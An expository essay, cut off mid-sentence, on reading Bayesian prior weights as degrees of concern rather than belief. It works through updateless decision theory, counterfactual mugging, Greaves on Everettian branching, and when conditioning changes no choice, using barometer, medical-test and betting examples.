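# Bayesian Conditioning as Ceasing to Care About Excluded Worlds

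## Prior weights, conditioning and choosing a policy

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule for taking evidence into account. It drops every possibility that conflicts with the evidence and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose under uncertainty, normally treat this as a change of belief. Some instead take the number an agent attaches to a possibility as a measure of how much the agent cares about it, so an agent who conditions on evidence stops caring about whatever the evidence excludes. This interpretation owes much to discussions in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. The choice of interpretation makes no difference in most everyday choices, but it matters when an agent's action in one situation affects what happens in another situation that the agent already knows did not arise.

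### Worlds, weights and conditioning

A world, here, is a complete way things could go, including everything the agent observes in it. Its description leaves open only the agent's own choice and whatever follows from that choice. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Each world also has a prior weight, the number that multiplies its utility before the agent takes any evidence into account. Prior weights are never negative, and together they sum to one. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

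EU(*a*) = Σ p(*w*) × U(*w*, *a*)

where the sum runs over all worlds *w*, p(*w*) is the prior weight of *w*, and U(*w*, *a*) is the utility of the way *w* turns out if the agent does *a*. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the largest sum. The formula needs p(*w*) only as a multiplier, and it works the same whatever one takes the multiplier to mean.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, describes conditioning in these terms. He starts from a set of possible world-histories, at most countably many, with weights that sum to one. An observer who sees an event E can rule out every history in which E does not occur. The observer sets those weights to zero and divides each surviving weight by the total of the survivors, P(E):

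p(*w* | E) = p(*w*) / P(E) if E occurs in *w*, and 0 otherwise.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. Worlds that conflict with what the agent has observed are its excluded worlds.

For a small case, take a farmer who wants to know whether a storm will come tonight and who owns a barometer.

| World | Prior weight | Weight once the barometer falls |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, barometer falls | 0.24 | 0.60 |
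| No storm, barometer falls | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Storm, barometer steady | 0.06 | 0 |
| No storm, barometer steady | 0.54 | 0 |

The two surviving weights add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives 0.60 and 0.40. Their ratio is still three to two, because conditioning never changes the ratio between the weights of surviving worlds. Suppose that harvesting today is worth 60 in any weather, while waiting is worth 100 if no storm comes and nothing if one does. On the prior weights, waiting is worth 0.70 × 100 = 70, which is better than harvesting. Once the barometer has fallen, waiting is worth only 0.40 × 100 = 40, so the farmer should harvest.

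The farmer could also choose a policy in the morning, before looking at the barometer. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies. On the prior weights, harvesting if the barometer falls and waiting if it stays steady has an expected utility of 0.40 × 60 + 0.54 × 100 = 78. Always waiting gives 70, always harvesting gives 60, and waiting if the barometer falls but harvesting if it stays steady gives 52.

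An updateful agent observes, conditions, and picks the action that is best by the remaining weights. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by the prior weights, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it makes. The farmer does the same thing under either procedure. The updateless farmer still consults the barometer, though the word "updateless" can suggest an agent that ignores what it sees. He just never discards the prior weights. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010), a short exposition by a pseudonymous forum member, summarizes the updateless procedure as choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility, using prior rather than posterior probabilities.

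Dai had proposed the procedure in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He describes a decision algorithm that comes with a list of programs it "cares about", each representing a way the universe might run, and with preferences about how they run. When an input arrives, the algorithm can ignore any program that its output will not affect. Dai writes that it does not need to set the probabilities of those programs to zero and renormalise.

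### Four readings of the weights

If an agent can act well without ever conditioning, this raises the question of what its prior weights measure. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009), Dai listed four answers, all of which he had considered or held at some point.

The most familiar answer is that only one possible world is real and a world's weight is the agent's degree of belief that it is the real one. Dai finds it arbitrary that one particular world should be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so on this view we are very lucky to be here. Before observing anything, nobody has information about the process that made one world real, so there is nothing to base the weights on.

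Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real and that a weight is the agent's belief about which one it is in. Before any observation there seems to be no reason to expect one world over another, which argues for equal weights. But equal weights can't sum to 1 if there are infinitely many worlds. In the discussion under the post, Dai gives the example of one world for each whole number, where the total is infinite if every world has the same positive weight and zero if every world has zero weight. Some commenters proposed spreading the weight evenly over a continuum, as one can over the interval from 0 to 1. Another replied that "evenly" means nothing without a way of measuring distance between worlds, and that choosing one is as arbitrary as choosing the weights directly.

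Worlds might also differ in how real they are, and a world's weight would then be the amount of reality it has. Forum members call this "measure" or "reality fluid". Dai's objections are much the same as those to a single real world. It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and nobody starts out knowing what process determines how real each world is.

The remaining interpretation is that all possible worlds are real and a prior weight measures how much the agent cares about each one. This is less odd than it sounds, because the weights only multiply utilities, so doubling a world's weight has the same effect on the sum as doubling what is at stake there. Dai finds the weights arbitrary here too, but thinks this may be less of a problem because an agent is "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also describes the move less favorably, as adding another hard problem to the pile called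 "values", where it may never be solved.

Dai leans towards the caring reading because he thinks every reading involves some arbitrariness and it is least of a problem for this one. Prior weights are supposed to express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. His example is the universal distribution, which treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) fed with random input. Someone has to choose the machine, and the choice affects which worlds get large weights. Dai doesn't think we avoid this problem if evolution has built useful information into our genes. We can trust that information only so far as evolution itself approximates Bayesian updating, and the same question then arises about the prior that evolution started from. He also thinks the caring reading fits well with the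 view that conditioning is an approximation to updateless choice which works in most situations.

This argument appeals to which reading is more comfortable. It gives a reason to prefer one reading if the weights must be arbitrary, but it does not show that they must be. The sharpest objection in the comments was that the preferred reading licenses wishful thinking. If no fact settles which world is real, why not put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well? The reply in the thread was that people do not care that way. If you were convinced by a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets? Someone who would carry on much as before already cares more about simple, lawful worlds than about convenient ones. That seems right as a description of most people, but it gives the sceptic no reason why they ought to care that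 way.

Dai has grown less sure. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he does not know whether updateless decision theory (UDT) is even on the right track. One of the open problems he lists concerns anthropic reasoning, or reasoning from the fact of one's own existence or position. UDT turns disputes about anthropic reasoning into differences of preference, and Dai asks whether that is correct and where the preferences are supposed to come from. In the replies, discussing how an agent should choose its prior in a different theory, developed by Vanessa Kosoy, he says that "it's subjective/arbitrary" would be a pretty unsatisfying answer. In 2009 he had counted tolerance of arbitrary weights as a point in favour of the caring reading.

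### Counterfactual mugging

The meaning of the weights made no difference to the farmer, since both procedures led to the same harvest. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had already published a case where the two procedures give different results. His *Counterfactual Mugging* appeared on 19 March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Nesov stipulates that you had no warning, so you could not bind yourself in advance. You will also never see Omega again, and paying changes nothing else that will happen.

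Consider the problem first from before the toss, when heads and tails each have a weight of 0.5. Someone who would pay on tails can expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and someone who would refuse can expect nothing, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. Now condition on tails. Heads is an excluded world and its weight drops to zero, while the weight of tails rises to one. Paying is worth 1 × (−$100) = −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An updateful agent therefore refuses, and an updateless agent pays. The same person, with the same utilities, ranks the two plans one way before the toss and the other way after it, a pattern that decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.

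The predictor need not be perfect for this result to hold. In Dai's version of the problem, which swaps heads and tails, the agent pays if paying makes the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With Nesov's amounts, any margin over one percentage point is enough. Paying costs $100 in one world, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth $100 in the other, which has equal weight.

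The choice of policy depends on the prior weights, including those of worlds that contain no Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before meeting either, you give No-mega a weight of *p* and Omega a weight of 1 − *p*. The policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent therefore needs good prior weights even for encounters it never has.

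Nesov observes that with notice you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay, and then paying would be cheaper even after tails. Without notice, he says, only your own way of reasoning determines whether you give Omega the $100, and he ends by asking whether giving it up counts as winning. Intuitions vary with how the problem is described. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the problem reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people agree to pay once Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers.

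The disagreement depends partly on what the weights mean. The sum that favours paying uses 0.5 for heads, but by the time Omega asks for money you know that the coin landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, asks where the 0.5s come from. If they are degrees of belief about how this coin landed, they are out of date, and it is hard to see why anyone should act on them. If they measure concern, they need not be out of date, because you can be certain that you are in the tails world and still care as much as ever about how things go in the heads world. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) takes the updateless side, arguing that your decision affects both worlds, that they have equal weight, and that learning you are in the tails world changes neither fact.

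A comment under Dai's list of readings also separates certainty from concern. Someone had explained the caring reading by saying that you assign one half to a coin landing heads because you care equally about the selves who will see heads and the selves who will see tails. The commenter asked about an altruist who learns that the coin came up tails but still cares about the heads worlds. Wouldn't he still be practically certain that the coin came up tails in his own world? He would, so his certainty about where he is cannot be the same quantity as his concern for each world. An updateful agent in his place would change its concern to follow its certainty.

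On the view studied here, an agent who conditions on its evidence stops caring about the worlds the evidence excludes. If so, conditioning changes the agent's values, either along with its beliefs or instead of them.

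## Conditioning written as a loss of concern

A formula makes the claim exact. Write c(*w*) for a world's prior weight, read as concern, and U(*w*, π) for its utility if the agent follows the policy π. Before any evidence comes in, the policy is worth

V(π) = Σ c(*w*) × U(*w*, π)

where the sum runs over all worlds. Suppose the agent then observes E. It keeps its weights and utilities as they were, but sums only over the worlds in which E occurs:

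V_E(π) = Σ c(*w*) × U(*w*, π), for *w* in E only.

In the second formula, the agent is indifferent to what happens in the excluded worlds. The interpretation adds only this indifference to the arithmetic.

Textbook conditioning also divides by c(E), the total weight of the worlds in E, which turns V_E(π) into V_E(π) / c(E). Since c(E) is positive and the same for every policy, the division preserves the ranking of policies. It also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between their values, so the agent would make the same choices among gambles over policies.

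This requires the total c(E) to be greater than zero and E to pick out the same worlds whatever the agent does. If c(E) is zero, textbook conditioning is undefined, while V_E gives every policy a value of zero, so an agent that ends up in worlds it never cared about has no reason to do one thing rather than another. If the agent's policy affects which worlds survive, c(E) varies from policy to policy, and dividing by it can change the ranking of the policies.

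### Three descriptions of one choice

An agent gives three worlds weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A bet gains 4 in the first world, loses 6 in the second and loses 2 in the third, and declining is worth 0 in every world. On the prior weights the bet is worth 2 − 1.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the agent should decline. The agent then observes something that excludes the third world. On the unscaled weights of the two remaining worlds, the bet is worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Dividing by their total weight of 0.8 gives 0.25, the same value as using the rescaled weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Both values are positive, so the agent should now accept with or without rescaling.

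There are at least three ways to describe how the evidence changed this agent. In the usual one, the agent has new beliefs and its old utilities. In another, it keeps all its old weights, including the 0.2, but now assigns the third world the same utility whatever it does. In the last, it keeps its old utilities but has stopped caring about the third world.

| Description | Weights | Utility in the third world | Accept | Decline |
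|---|---|---|---|---|
| New beliefs, old utilities | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | −2 or 0, as before | 0.25 | 0 |
| Old weights, flat utility | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10 either way | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Concern withdrawn | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | −2 or 0, as before | 0.2 | 0 |

The 10 in the middle row is arbitrary, since any other constant would change both values by the same amount and leave accepting ahead by 0.2. For a fixed E, the three descriptions rank any set of policies the same way, because their values differ only by a factor and a constant that are the same for every policy. An observer therefore could not tell which description was true of this agent from its choices after the evidence, however many there were.

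### Why choices don't separate weight from utility

Even before any evidence arrives, a world enters the sum only through the product c(*w*) × U(*w*, π). Multiplying a world's weight by any positive number and dividing all the utilities in that world by the same number leaves the product unchanged. In the example, the agent who has seen the evidence gives the surviving worlds weights of 0.625 and 0.375 and faces a gain of 4 in the first or a loss of 6 in the second. Another agent gives both worlds a weight of 0.5, but things matter to it 1.25 times as much in the first world and 0.75 times as much in the second. It values the bet at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4.5 = 0.25, the same as the first agent does. The two agents will agree on this bet and every other bet across those worlds, though one thinks the first world is more likely and the other thinks the worlds are equally likely but cares more about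 what happens in the first.

This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from betting odds. The farmer whose barometer has fallen now gives a storm a weight of 0.6. Suppose a storm would ruin him, so that a coin would be worth twice as much to him after a storm as after a calm night. A coin payable only if there is a storm is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to him now, and a coin payable only if there isn't is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so he will trade three calm-night coins for one storm coin. An onlooker who assumes a coin is worth the same to him in any weather will conclude that he thinks a storm three times as likely as a calm night, and so gives it a probability of 0.75, when he actually gives it 0.6. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which world it arrives in.

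The standard way to derive beliefs from preferences is due to the statistician Leonard Savage, and Greaves (2003) outlines it compactly in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Savage separates the states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from consequences, which the agent values. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If the agent would rather get the better of two consequences when one event occurs (and the worse one otherwise) than when a second event occurs, then by definition the agent finds the first event more probable. Given some further conditions on preferences, such as transitivity, Savage proves that there is exactly one probability measure, and a value function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected value.

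Savage's value function assigns a number to each consequence, regardless of the state in which it occurs. So his theorem gives a unique probability measure only among representations where a prize is worth the same in every state. If values can vary by state, we can change the probabilities and rescale the values in each state to compensate, and the new pair will fit the same preferences exactly, even if those preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

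Most people assume that an apple is about as good in one world as in another, and given that assumption, the odds at which they bet do measure what they expect, so beliefs are not a fiction. But the assumption is itself a judgement about value, and it is harder to apply to the worlds in the formula than to Savage's states. A consequence such as eating an apple can occur in many states, so we can ask whether it is equally good in all of them. A complete world contains everything that happens, so it cannot occur inside another world. To compare two worlds, the agent has to pick out something both could share, such as one more happy life, and decide that it counts equally in each. Someone who reads the weights as concern either declines to make that decision or makes it differently.

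### Whether this is more than a relabelling

If the same choices fit all three descriptions, one can ask what talking about a change of values adds. Greaves would call part of the dispute verbal. She holds that probability is defined by its role in guiding rational action, so anything that plays this role counts as probability, and readers who disagree are only disagreeing about a word. But in the case she studies, the description in terms of belief seems to be false.

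Greaves is writing about the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of a splitting universe. Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle. One of her successors will see "up" and the other will see "down". Greaves argues that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that she will see up and she knows that she will see down, though no successor will see both. The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued that Alice should expect to become exactly one of the two without knowing which. Greaves replies that Alice can be uncertain only if there is a fact she doesn't know, and there is no further fact about which successor is the real Alice.

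Alice still needs weights to make decisions. Greaves supposes that if Alice signs a form, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, olives −1 and nothing 0. Then Alice should sign if she cares more about the spin-down successor. With weights of 0.6 for down and 0.4 for up, for example, signing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Alice is certain that both outcomes will occur, so these weights can't be degrees of belief about which one will, but they can be degrees of concern for her successors.

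Greaves tentatively argues that a measure of concern can be used to learn from evidence. Her argument is modelled on the "Dutch book" argument for conditioning, in which a bookmaker sells an agent a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The agent first bets on whether some result A will occur, at odds that match its degree of belief in A. It then learns the result, revises its confidence in a theory, and takes two more bets at its new odds. If it revises in any way other than by conditioning, the bookmaker can arrange the three bets so that the agent loses whatever happens. In the branching case, the agent's concern for the A-branch sets the odds for the first bet, and an agent that doesn't condition can be made to lose on every branch, which Greaves thinks is just as bad.

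Greaves does not claim that this settles the matter. She finds it worrying that the argument has no force against an agent who treats the result as irrelevant to the theory and keeps its old confidence. The farmer's coins are also a problem. She suggests that the odds at which the agent is indifferent might define how much it cares about a branch, but this works only if the stakes are worth the same to both successors.

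Branching shows that concern and belief can differ before the evidence arrives, and counterfactual mugging shows that they can also differ afterwards. In the three-world example, suppose that the loss of 2 in the third world happens because a reliable predictor there penalises anyone who would accept the bet after seeing the evidence. Once the agent has seen the evidence, it is certain that it is not in the third world. If it no longer cares about that world, it values the bet at 0.2 and accepts. If it is just as certain but still cares as much as before, it includes the penalty, values the bet at −0.2, and declines. These two agents have made the same observation and agree about where they are, so it is hard to see what else could separate them except what they care about. "Change of values" therefore does describe something, at least when an agent that is already certain it is not in the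 third world stops caring about it. However, all three descriptions in the table fit the agent who accepts, so its choices can't show which one is right.

The readings also differ over what counts as a mistake. Suppose two physicists give very different prior weights to a theory, and an experiment then refutes it. On the ordinary reading, the one who favoured the theory expected the wrong thing. On the caring reading, she can say that she never expected anything. She cared more about worlds where the theory holds, and has learned that she isn't in one of them. The same reply could defend any prediction, however implausible, which is a real drawback of the caring reading. When a belief fares badly against evidence, its holder has some reason to think that she weighed things badly, but it is not clear that a pattern of concern ever gives her such a reason.

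### Which worlds lose concern

People who read the weights as concern disagree about what evidence does to that concern. For Greaves, concern follows whatever matters to a person in survival. She leaves open what that is and calls it the R*-relation as a placeholder. The relation holds to different degrees between Alice and each of her successors, but not between the successors, because neither is the other's future. If concern follows only this relation, the successor who sees "up" has no such stake in the "down" branch, even though that branch is as real as her own. She stops caring about the excluded world because of her own position, and the concern she loses is a kind of self-interest. Greaves notes that the relation could instead be taken to hold between whole branches, to avoid the emphasis on the self.

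Greaves also gives her agents much less freedom than Dai does, since he allowed the weights to be arbitrary. She thinks a rational agent should care about each branch in proportion to its squared amplitude, a quantity assigned by quantum mechanics. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had claimed to derive this from axioms of rational choice. Under one axiom, an agent should not mind how a device carries out a measurement, so long as the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. Greaves thinks this is hard to justify without uncertainty, because different devices may produce different numbers of branches, and someone who cared equally about every successor would care which device was used.

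She has another reason for rejecting equal concern. There is no definite number of successors to divide it among, because the number of branches depends on how finely one divides them, and nothing in the physics fixes that choice. In the end she accepts the squared amplitudes more or less as a primitive, and compares this to caring about one's own future. Someone who didn't care about their own future would be consistent, but we would still think they ought to care.

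Pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, which LessWrong members discussed in 2014, ties concern to the agent's existence. Let m(*w*, π) be 1 if the agent making the decision exists in *w* as a conscious observer when it follows π, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then chooses the policy with the largest value of

Σ c(*w*) × m(*w*, π) × U(*w*, π).

This is the flat-utility description with the constant set to zero. The agent doesn't rule out any world as impossible, but it is indifferent to worlds where it isn't there to observe anything. Ordinary conditioning would instead divide this sum by Σ c(*w*) × m(*w*, π), the total weight of the worlds where the agent exists. If that total is the same for every policy, both procedures choose the same policy, because dividing by the same positive number doesn't change how the policies rank. The total can stay the same even when the policy changes which worlds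 the agent exists in, as long as the weights gained and lost are equal.

When the total weight varies between policies, the choice of zero on the utility scale matters. Suppose that under policy A the agent exists in worlds with a total weight of 0.5, each worth 10, and that under policy B it exists in worlds with a total weight of 0.8, each worth 7. The pseudo-Bayesian sums are 5 and 5.6, so B wins. Subtracting 10 from every utility should not change the ranking, but the sums become 0 and −2.4, and A wins. Dividing each sum by its total weight favours A both times. The pseudo-Bayesian ranking changes because the formula adds an assumption that a world without the agent has a value of zero.

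If the formula is only meant to reproduce conditioning, nothing in conditioning supplies that value. If it describes what the agent wants, then the agent is selfish to a strange degree. It would not care what happens to anyone, itself included, in any world where the particular observer now deciding never came to exist. A few people may have such preferences, but it would be odd to treat them as normal.

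Other writers don't withdraw concern from any world. Scott Garrabrant has proposed caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their mathematical laws, as David Matolcsi recounts in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. The resulting weights are similar to those of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that starts from the universal distribution. Garrabrant's weights depend only on each world's mathematics, so observations don't change them. An agent that adopts them will still spend its time on its own surroundings, because those are what it can change.

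An obvious objection is that such an agent has no expectations. It cares more about simple worlds, but that seems to give it no reason to anticipate seeing one. A defender can answer that the agent's actions matter more to it in the cases where it observes something simple, so it prepares for those cases, and can then ask what anticipation adds to preparation. It may add nothing to planning, since an agent that carries an umbrella exactly when a believer in rain would gets the same protection. But people also want to know why the world they see is so orderly. The defender has to reject this as a bad question, because calling order unlikely already assumes some measure of how likely worlds are. This reply is consistent, though many people will feel that it dismisses a question they still have.

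Matolcsi accepts that the weights express how much one cares about each world, but he rejects simplicity as the main thing to care about. He would rather spread his concern over many ways of weighting worlds. One of them ranks universes by how dramatic they are and gives half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He initially gives only about 0.1 percent of his concern to weightings based on mathematical simplicity. He suspects that anyone who starts out caring only about simple worlds is cheating, because simplicity became appealing to us after we saw how well simple physical laws predict things. He thinks that preference already includes an update on evidence.

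When Matolcsi observes a world that seems to run on a few simple laws, with no dragons in it, he cares about the dramatic worlds as much as before but estimates that he can do less for them. He guesses that after this observation about 20 percent of his influence on what he cares about comes through the weightings that have nothing to do with simplicity. He lowers this to 10 percent to allow for the unusual importance of the present time, and then to 1 percent because he knows so little about what would help such worlds. He says the numbers are more or less made up, but the procedure serves the same purpose as conditioning without reducing his concern for any world. He uses it to replace probabilities altogether, so that he would bet on a theory at odds given by the share of his influence that comes from worlds where the theory is true.

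This share can differ a good deal from an ordinary probability. In one of Matolcsi's examples, two theories seem equally plausible, and both describe a million real worlds. Under theory A all of them are habitable, while under theory B only one is, and B doesn't specify which. We are alive in a world that could be that one. A common rule for such cases favours theories in proportion to how many observers like us they contain, which gives B odds of about one in a million. Matolcsi also cares somewhat about the average life in worlds where B is true, however few such lives there are. With the weights he chooses, B gets about 8.3 percent. That seems more sensible, but he chose what to care about with that answer in mind.

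Critics object to this freedom. *PSA*, a forum post on the debate over how to weight possible worlds, contrasts the caring measure with an objective "reality fluid" and argues that the caring measure is a bit unmotivated, since intuitively our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. It is just as critical of the objective alternative, usually a simplicity prior, partly for the reason Dai gave about the universal distribution. When a commenter asked about an ordinary quantum coin, the reply was that its probabilities might combine the two, with physics supplying a measure over the outcomes and preferences then helping to set the betting odds. Greaves's position is similar. Physics supplies the squared amplitudes, and she requires a rational agent to care in proportion to them.

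## When dropping excluded worlds changes no choice

The farmer's actions after his barometer falls don't affect his harvest in the worlds where the barometer stays steady. A decision problem is separable if the payoff in each world depends only on the action the agent takes after the observation it makes in that world. Most everyday decisions are separable. In a separable problem, an agent that stops caring about excluded worlds makes the same choices as one that still cares about them as much as before.

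### Why the sum splits

Every world contains exactly one full observation, so the observations sort the worlds into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Philosophers call this a partition. Write π(*o*) for the action that policy π assigns to observation *o*, and u(*w*, *a*) for the utility of world *w* if the agent takes action *a* there. For each observation, define

F(*o*, *a*) = Σ c(*w*) × u(*w*, *a*), for worlds *w* containing *o* only.

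In a separable problem, the value of a policy by the prior weights is then one term per observation:

V(π) = Σ F(*o*, π(*o*)), summed over all observations *o*.

The term for *o* depends only on what the policy does after *o*. If some action has a larger F(*o*, *a*) than the one the policy takes after *o*, switching to it raises that term and leaves the others unchanged, so the original policy was not among the best. The best policies are therefore exactly those that take, after each observation, an action with the largest F(*o*, *a*).

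An agent that conditions on *o* ranks its actions by F(*o*, *a*) / c(*o*), where c(*o*) is the total weight of the worlds containing *o*. Dividing by a positive total doesn't change the ranking, so the same actions rank highest under F(*o*, *a*) alone.

The proof also requires that the agent can choose each action separately and that the value of a policy is a sum over worlds. A hospital that must write one rule for all patients, whatever their test results, can't choose separately for each result. The second condition can fail for people who dislike bets with unknown odds. Economists sometimes model them as judging a plan by its worst expected result across several sets of weights, and the worst expected result for a whole plan need not be the sum of the worst expected results for each observation. According to Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective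 Beliefs*, people with such preferences must violate either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the rule that a choice ignores every branch that can no longer be reached. Expected utility with Bayesian updating is compatible with both. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

### A medical test

A doctor tests for a disease that 1 percent of her patients have. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of ill patients and 9 percent of healthy ones. Treatment is worth 100 if the patient is ill and −5 if the patient is healthy, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way.

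| World | Prior weight | Value of treating | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.0090 | 100 | 0.9000 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.0891 | −5 | −0.4455 |
| Ill, negative | 0.0010 | 100 | 0.1000 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.9009 | −5 | −4.5045 |

Treating after a positive result contributes 0.9 − 0.4455 = 0.4545 to the sum, and treating after a negative result contributes 0.1 − 4.5045 = −4.4045. The four policies are worth:

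| | Don't treat on a negative | Treat on a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Treat on a positive | 0.4545 | −3.95 |
| Don't treat on a positive | 0 | −4.4045 |

Treating after a negative result lowers the value by 4.4045 in either row, and treating after a positive result raises it by 0.4545 in either column. Neither decision changes the other's value, so the doctor can make them one at a time.

Conditioning gives the same advice. The doctor should treat if the probability of illness is above 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. After a positive result, the probability is 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9.2 percent, and treating is worth 0.4545 / 0.0981 = 4.63. After a negative result, the probability is about 0.11 percent and treating is worth −4.88.

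Now take a second doctor, who never conditions. She sees the same positive result but still cares as much as before about how things go in the worlds where the result was negative. Her sum covers all four worlds. The terms for the two negative-result worlds stay the same whatever she does now, and the other two favour treatment by 0.4545, so she treats. Her margin is about a tenth of the first doctor's 4.63 only because she hasn't rescaled her weights.

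The second doctor differs from a doctor who sees the positive result, leaves the probability of illness at 1 percent, and asks whether to treat. He gets 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 5 = −3.95 and sends the patient home. His sum applies the treatment in worlds where the result was negative, although he is deciding only what to do after a positive one. The second doctor keeps track of which worlds her action affects. For her, 9.2 percent is still the right number to use for this patient, because it is the share of the weight she can still influence that falls on worlds where the patient is ill. In this sense, updating remains meaningful for an agent whose concern never changes.

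Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* examines a similar rule for beliefs. Under this rule, a person has one fixed function, the "ur-prior", and at every moment her beliefs should equal that function conditioned on all the evidence she has. One reason to want such a rule is that people make mistakes. Suppose our first doctor mistakenly concludes from the positive result that illness is 50 percent likely, and a second, independent test then comes back negative. If she conditions the mistaken figure on the negative result, she gets 9.9 percent and treats. If she goes back to the original weights and conditions on both results, she gets 1.1 percent and doesn't treat. An agent that discards its old weights at each step can't make this correction. Keeping them is therefore a practical advantage even in separable problems, but only for agents that make mistakes.

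### The usual arguments for conditioning

The best-known defences of conditioning rely on the same splitting, so it is worth asking what they establish if the weights measure concern.

Brown's *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976) gives a practical argument for conditioning, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a philosophy blog post, restates it with a proof. Suppose an agent knows that it will learn with certainty exactly one proposition from some partition, and that it will then choose whatever is best by its new degrees of belief. It has to decide now which rule to use for revising its beliefs. Given its current beliefs, it expects conditioning to do at least as well as any other rule in every decision problem, and strictly better in some. The proof compares the rules within the group of worlds where each proposition is true, then adds up the results.

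For example, a doctor who ignores how rare the disease is and starts from even odds will think illness 91 percent likely after a positive result and 9.9 percent likely after a negative one. Both figures are above her treatment threshold of 4.8 percent, so she treats everyone. By the correct weights, treating everyone is worth −3.95, while conditioning is worth 0.4545.

If the weights measure concern, Brown's theorem uses an agent's current concerns to compare plans for changing them. It counts against the doctor who starts from even odds and the one who stays at 1 percent. It doesn't cover the doctor who never conditions, because Brown's rules all produce new weights that the agent then uses to choose a single action, whereas she chooses a whole policy. In a separable problem, she does exactly as well as the doctor who conditions. So the theorem supports conditioning over other ways of revising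 the weights, but gives no reason to revise them at all.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to its evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 that a free observation never lowers the expected utility of a later decision, and raises it unless the same actions are best whatever is observed. The central step is that choosing the best action separately for each observation is at least as good as choosing the best single action for all of them. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each proved something similar earlier. Torsell (2024) traces this history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

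In the medical case, the best single action is to treat no one, which is worth 0, and the best policy using the test is worth 0.4545. The doctor should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 0.4545 to have the test. The test's value depends on how much treatment harms a healthy patient. If the harm is below about 0.11, she should treat everyone whatever the test shows, and if it is above about 10.1, she should treat no one, so in either case the test is worth nothing to her.

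The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out assumptions that are easy to miss in Good's proof. One is that looking must not change the thing observed. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will condition on what it learns and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into believing the opposite of the result has no reason to want to learn it.

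Good's theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which values an action by how well things can be expected to go given that one takes it. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem. A good predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. You may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and her predictions are just as accurate for people given this offer. An evidential decision theorist would decline to look. He knows that if he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Good's proof assumes that the states have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, but here the agent's choice is evidence about the state.

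Good's theorem applies when the agent is deciding whether to look, before any world has been excluded. On the concern reading, it shows why an agent that cares about many worlds should want to know which one it is in, since it can then do more good in each. It doesn't follow that the agent should care less about the excluded worlds after looking.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace practical payoffs with epistemic ones, which depend on an agent's degrees of belief and on how the world really is. They prove that conditioning is the only rule that maximises expected epistemic utility, under certain conditions. Accuracy is the usual example of such a payoff. Suppose the doctor must write down a number *x* for how likely it is that the patient is ill, and that her penalty is the squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for illness and 0 for health.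 After a positive result she wants to minimise

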